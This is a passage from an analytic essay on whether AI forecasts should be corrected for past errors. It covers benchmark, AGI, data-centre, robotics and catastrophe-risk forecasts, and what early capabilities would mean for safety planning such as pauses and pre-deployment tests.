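| Original forecast | 8 | 3 | 2 | End of 2039 |
| Capability takes half as long | 4 | 3 | 2 | End of 2035 |
| Every stage takes half as long | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | Mid-2033 |
| Capability takes half as long, the product twice as long | 4 | 6 | 2 | End of 2038 |

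If past errors show only that capability arrives earlier than forecast, the corrected date is 2035, and halving the whole wait would give too early a date. If deployment also takes longer than expected, the two corrections almost cancel. Real stages overlap, and a company might use AI to speed up the later ones, so an actual forecast would need a more complicated model.

Correcting benchmark forecasts may not change forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Raising that person's benchmark forecasts would not weaken their reason for expecting AGI late.

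The economists' growth forecast also depends little on how capable they expect AI to become. If their forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are treated as averages, 3.3% annual growth with rapid AI progress and 2.5% overall imply about 2.4% without it. Doubling the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 28% would raise the overall forecast only to about 2.6%. The economists could still be badly wrong, but the error would have to come mainly from their view of how capable AI affects an economy, and past forecasts of benchmark scores provide very little evidence about that.

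Past errors do not show whether forecasts of physical deployment are more likely to be too high or too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's late 2025 survey, the median expert forecast for the worldwide capacity of data centres that draw at least 100 megawatts was 92 gigawatts at the end of 2030. Capacity was 36 gigawatts in 2024, so reaching 92 requires growth of about 17% a year. Forecasters have overestimated carbon capture and underestimated spending on AI training. Data centres resemble both, because they are large construction projects and AI companies are paying for many of them.

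Robots need separate forecasts for capability and for the number in use. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Manufacturers would still need factories and parts, so the number of robots in use would grow much more slowly than new software can spread. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists cost, technical complexity, energy efficiency, safety and training data as obstacles to widespread use of humanoid robots. Better AI models would help with some of these, but a forecast correction based on test scores would not account for the rest.

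### Whether to correct at all

Forecasters learn from past errors, so anyone who corrects their new forecasts for those errors may be adjusting twice. The AI Digest respondents were already close on most benchmarks for 2025. Modestly raising all five of their forecasts to correct for the errors of 2021 would have improved the ones for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened the other three.

A bias can also reverse. In the February 2026 grading, the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted, according to a comment on Second Thoughts, but by November it was ahead of the prediction. Superforecasters were also more cautious than experts about AI in the XPT, but they now give earlier dates for AGI (2047 against 2050) and for eight-hour tasks. Good Judgment reports that they also expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench sooner than experts did (by 2028 against 2030).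 Moving superforecasters' dates earlier by more than experts' dates, as the XPT results suggest, would now widen the gap between the two groups.

Some corrected forecasts may never be checked against an outcome. To measure a time horizon of 270 hours, METR would need people to complete many tasks that each take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks. The large errors of earlier years also cannot recur on a test where the best score is already 94%.

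These are good reasons for a smaller correction, but leaving a forecast alone also requires an assumption, namely that past errors say nothing about the next one. A standard statistical compromise is

correction = average past error × n / (n + k)

where n is the number of independent past errors. The value of k is the variance of individual errors around a forecaster's bias, divided by the variance of the biases that seemed plausible beforehand. It is large if errors are mostly noise. With n = 3 and k = 3, the forecaster applies half the average error, which moves the time horizon forecast from 270 to about 330 hours. Leaving it at 270 means treating k as infinite, or being certain in advance that no bias exists. Moving it all the way to 390 means treating k as zero, as if three errors measured the bias perfectly.

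Evidence from other subjects favours a fairly large k. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that across about a million resolved questions and contracts, forecasts generally matched how often events occurred. However, the analysis found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, and AI may need different treatment from most subjects. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because leading forecasters underestimate its progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and it solved one in September. He adds that some experts don't think there is an anomaly, and a single 5% event is weak evidence of one.

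### Safety plans if capabilities come early

If the AI Futures Project and Amodei are both right, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive three to eight years before interpretability can reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align such a researcher, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. The gap could be even longer if past errors mean that capabilities tend to come earlier than forecast and protections later.

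Safety plans with fixed dates would then fail even if everyone met their deadlines. A company could instead agree not to use a model for AI research until it had passed specified safety tests. Governments would need to start early on whatever takes longest, such as passing laws and training inspectors. Methods that work without a full understanding of the model would also become more valuable, because they could be ready sooner.

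But the record for dangerous capabilities is mixed, and there are hardly any forecasts of protections to score. Institutions may also respond sooner than expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's first public release by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released both models, but it was close to what the experts had thought might take years.

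The same survey shows how much correcting a capability forecast can change a risk estimate. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The experts' overall figure was 2%, so even being certain of rapid progress would raise it only to 5%. Any further increase would have to come from expecting weaker protections or thinking capable AI is more dangerous. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that even LEAP's slowest scenario describes very fast progress. If so, the experts were comparing fast progress with even faster progress, and the risk if AI stalls could be lower than 1%.

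AI models forecast a smaller effect over a shorter period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the risk was 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67%.

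Experts disagree about risk by far more than this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late-2025 study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. Catastrophic meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. LEAP's experts gave answers that imply only about a 16% chance by 2031, even though their financial threshold was the same and their threshold for deaths was much lower (50). The two results are compatible only if the 18 risks overlap heavily. For a safety planner, choosing which experts to believe may therefore matter more than correcting either group for past bias.

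If capabilities don't in fact arrive early and protections late, a plan that assumes they do would cause harm. Researchers who expected a crisis in 2027 might drop slower work that would have been ready in time, such as explaining models completely. A pause would delay medical and economic benefits, and after a false alarm people might ignore a later, correct warning. Mowshowitz expects very fast progress but rejects any plan that has no fallback if the crucial events don't happen in 2027. Some measures, such as screening DNA orders and fixing software flaws, are useful whether or not the pattern holds. A pause is easier to justify under this uncertainty if it has a review date and published conditions for ending it.
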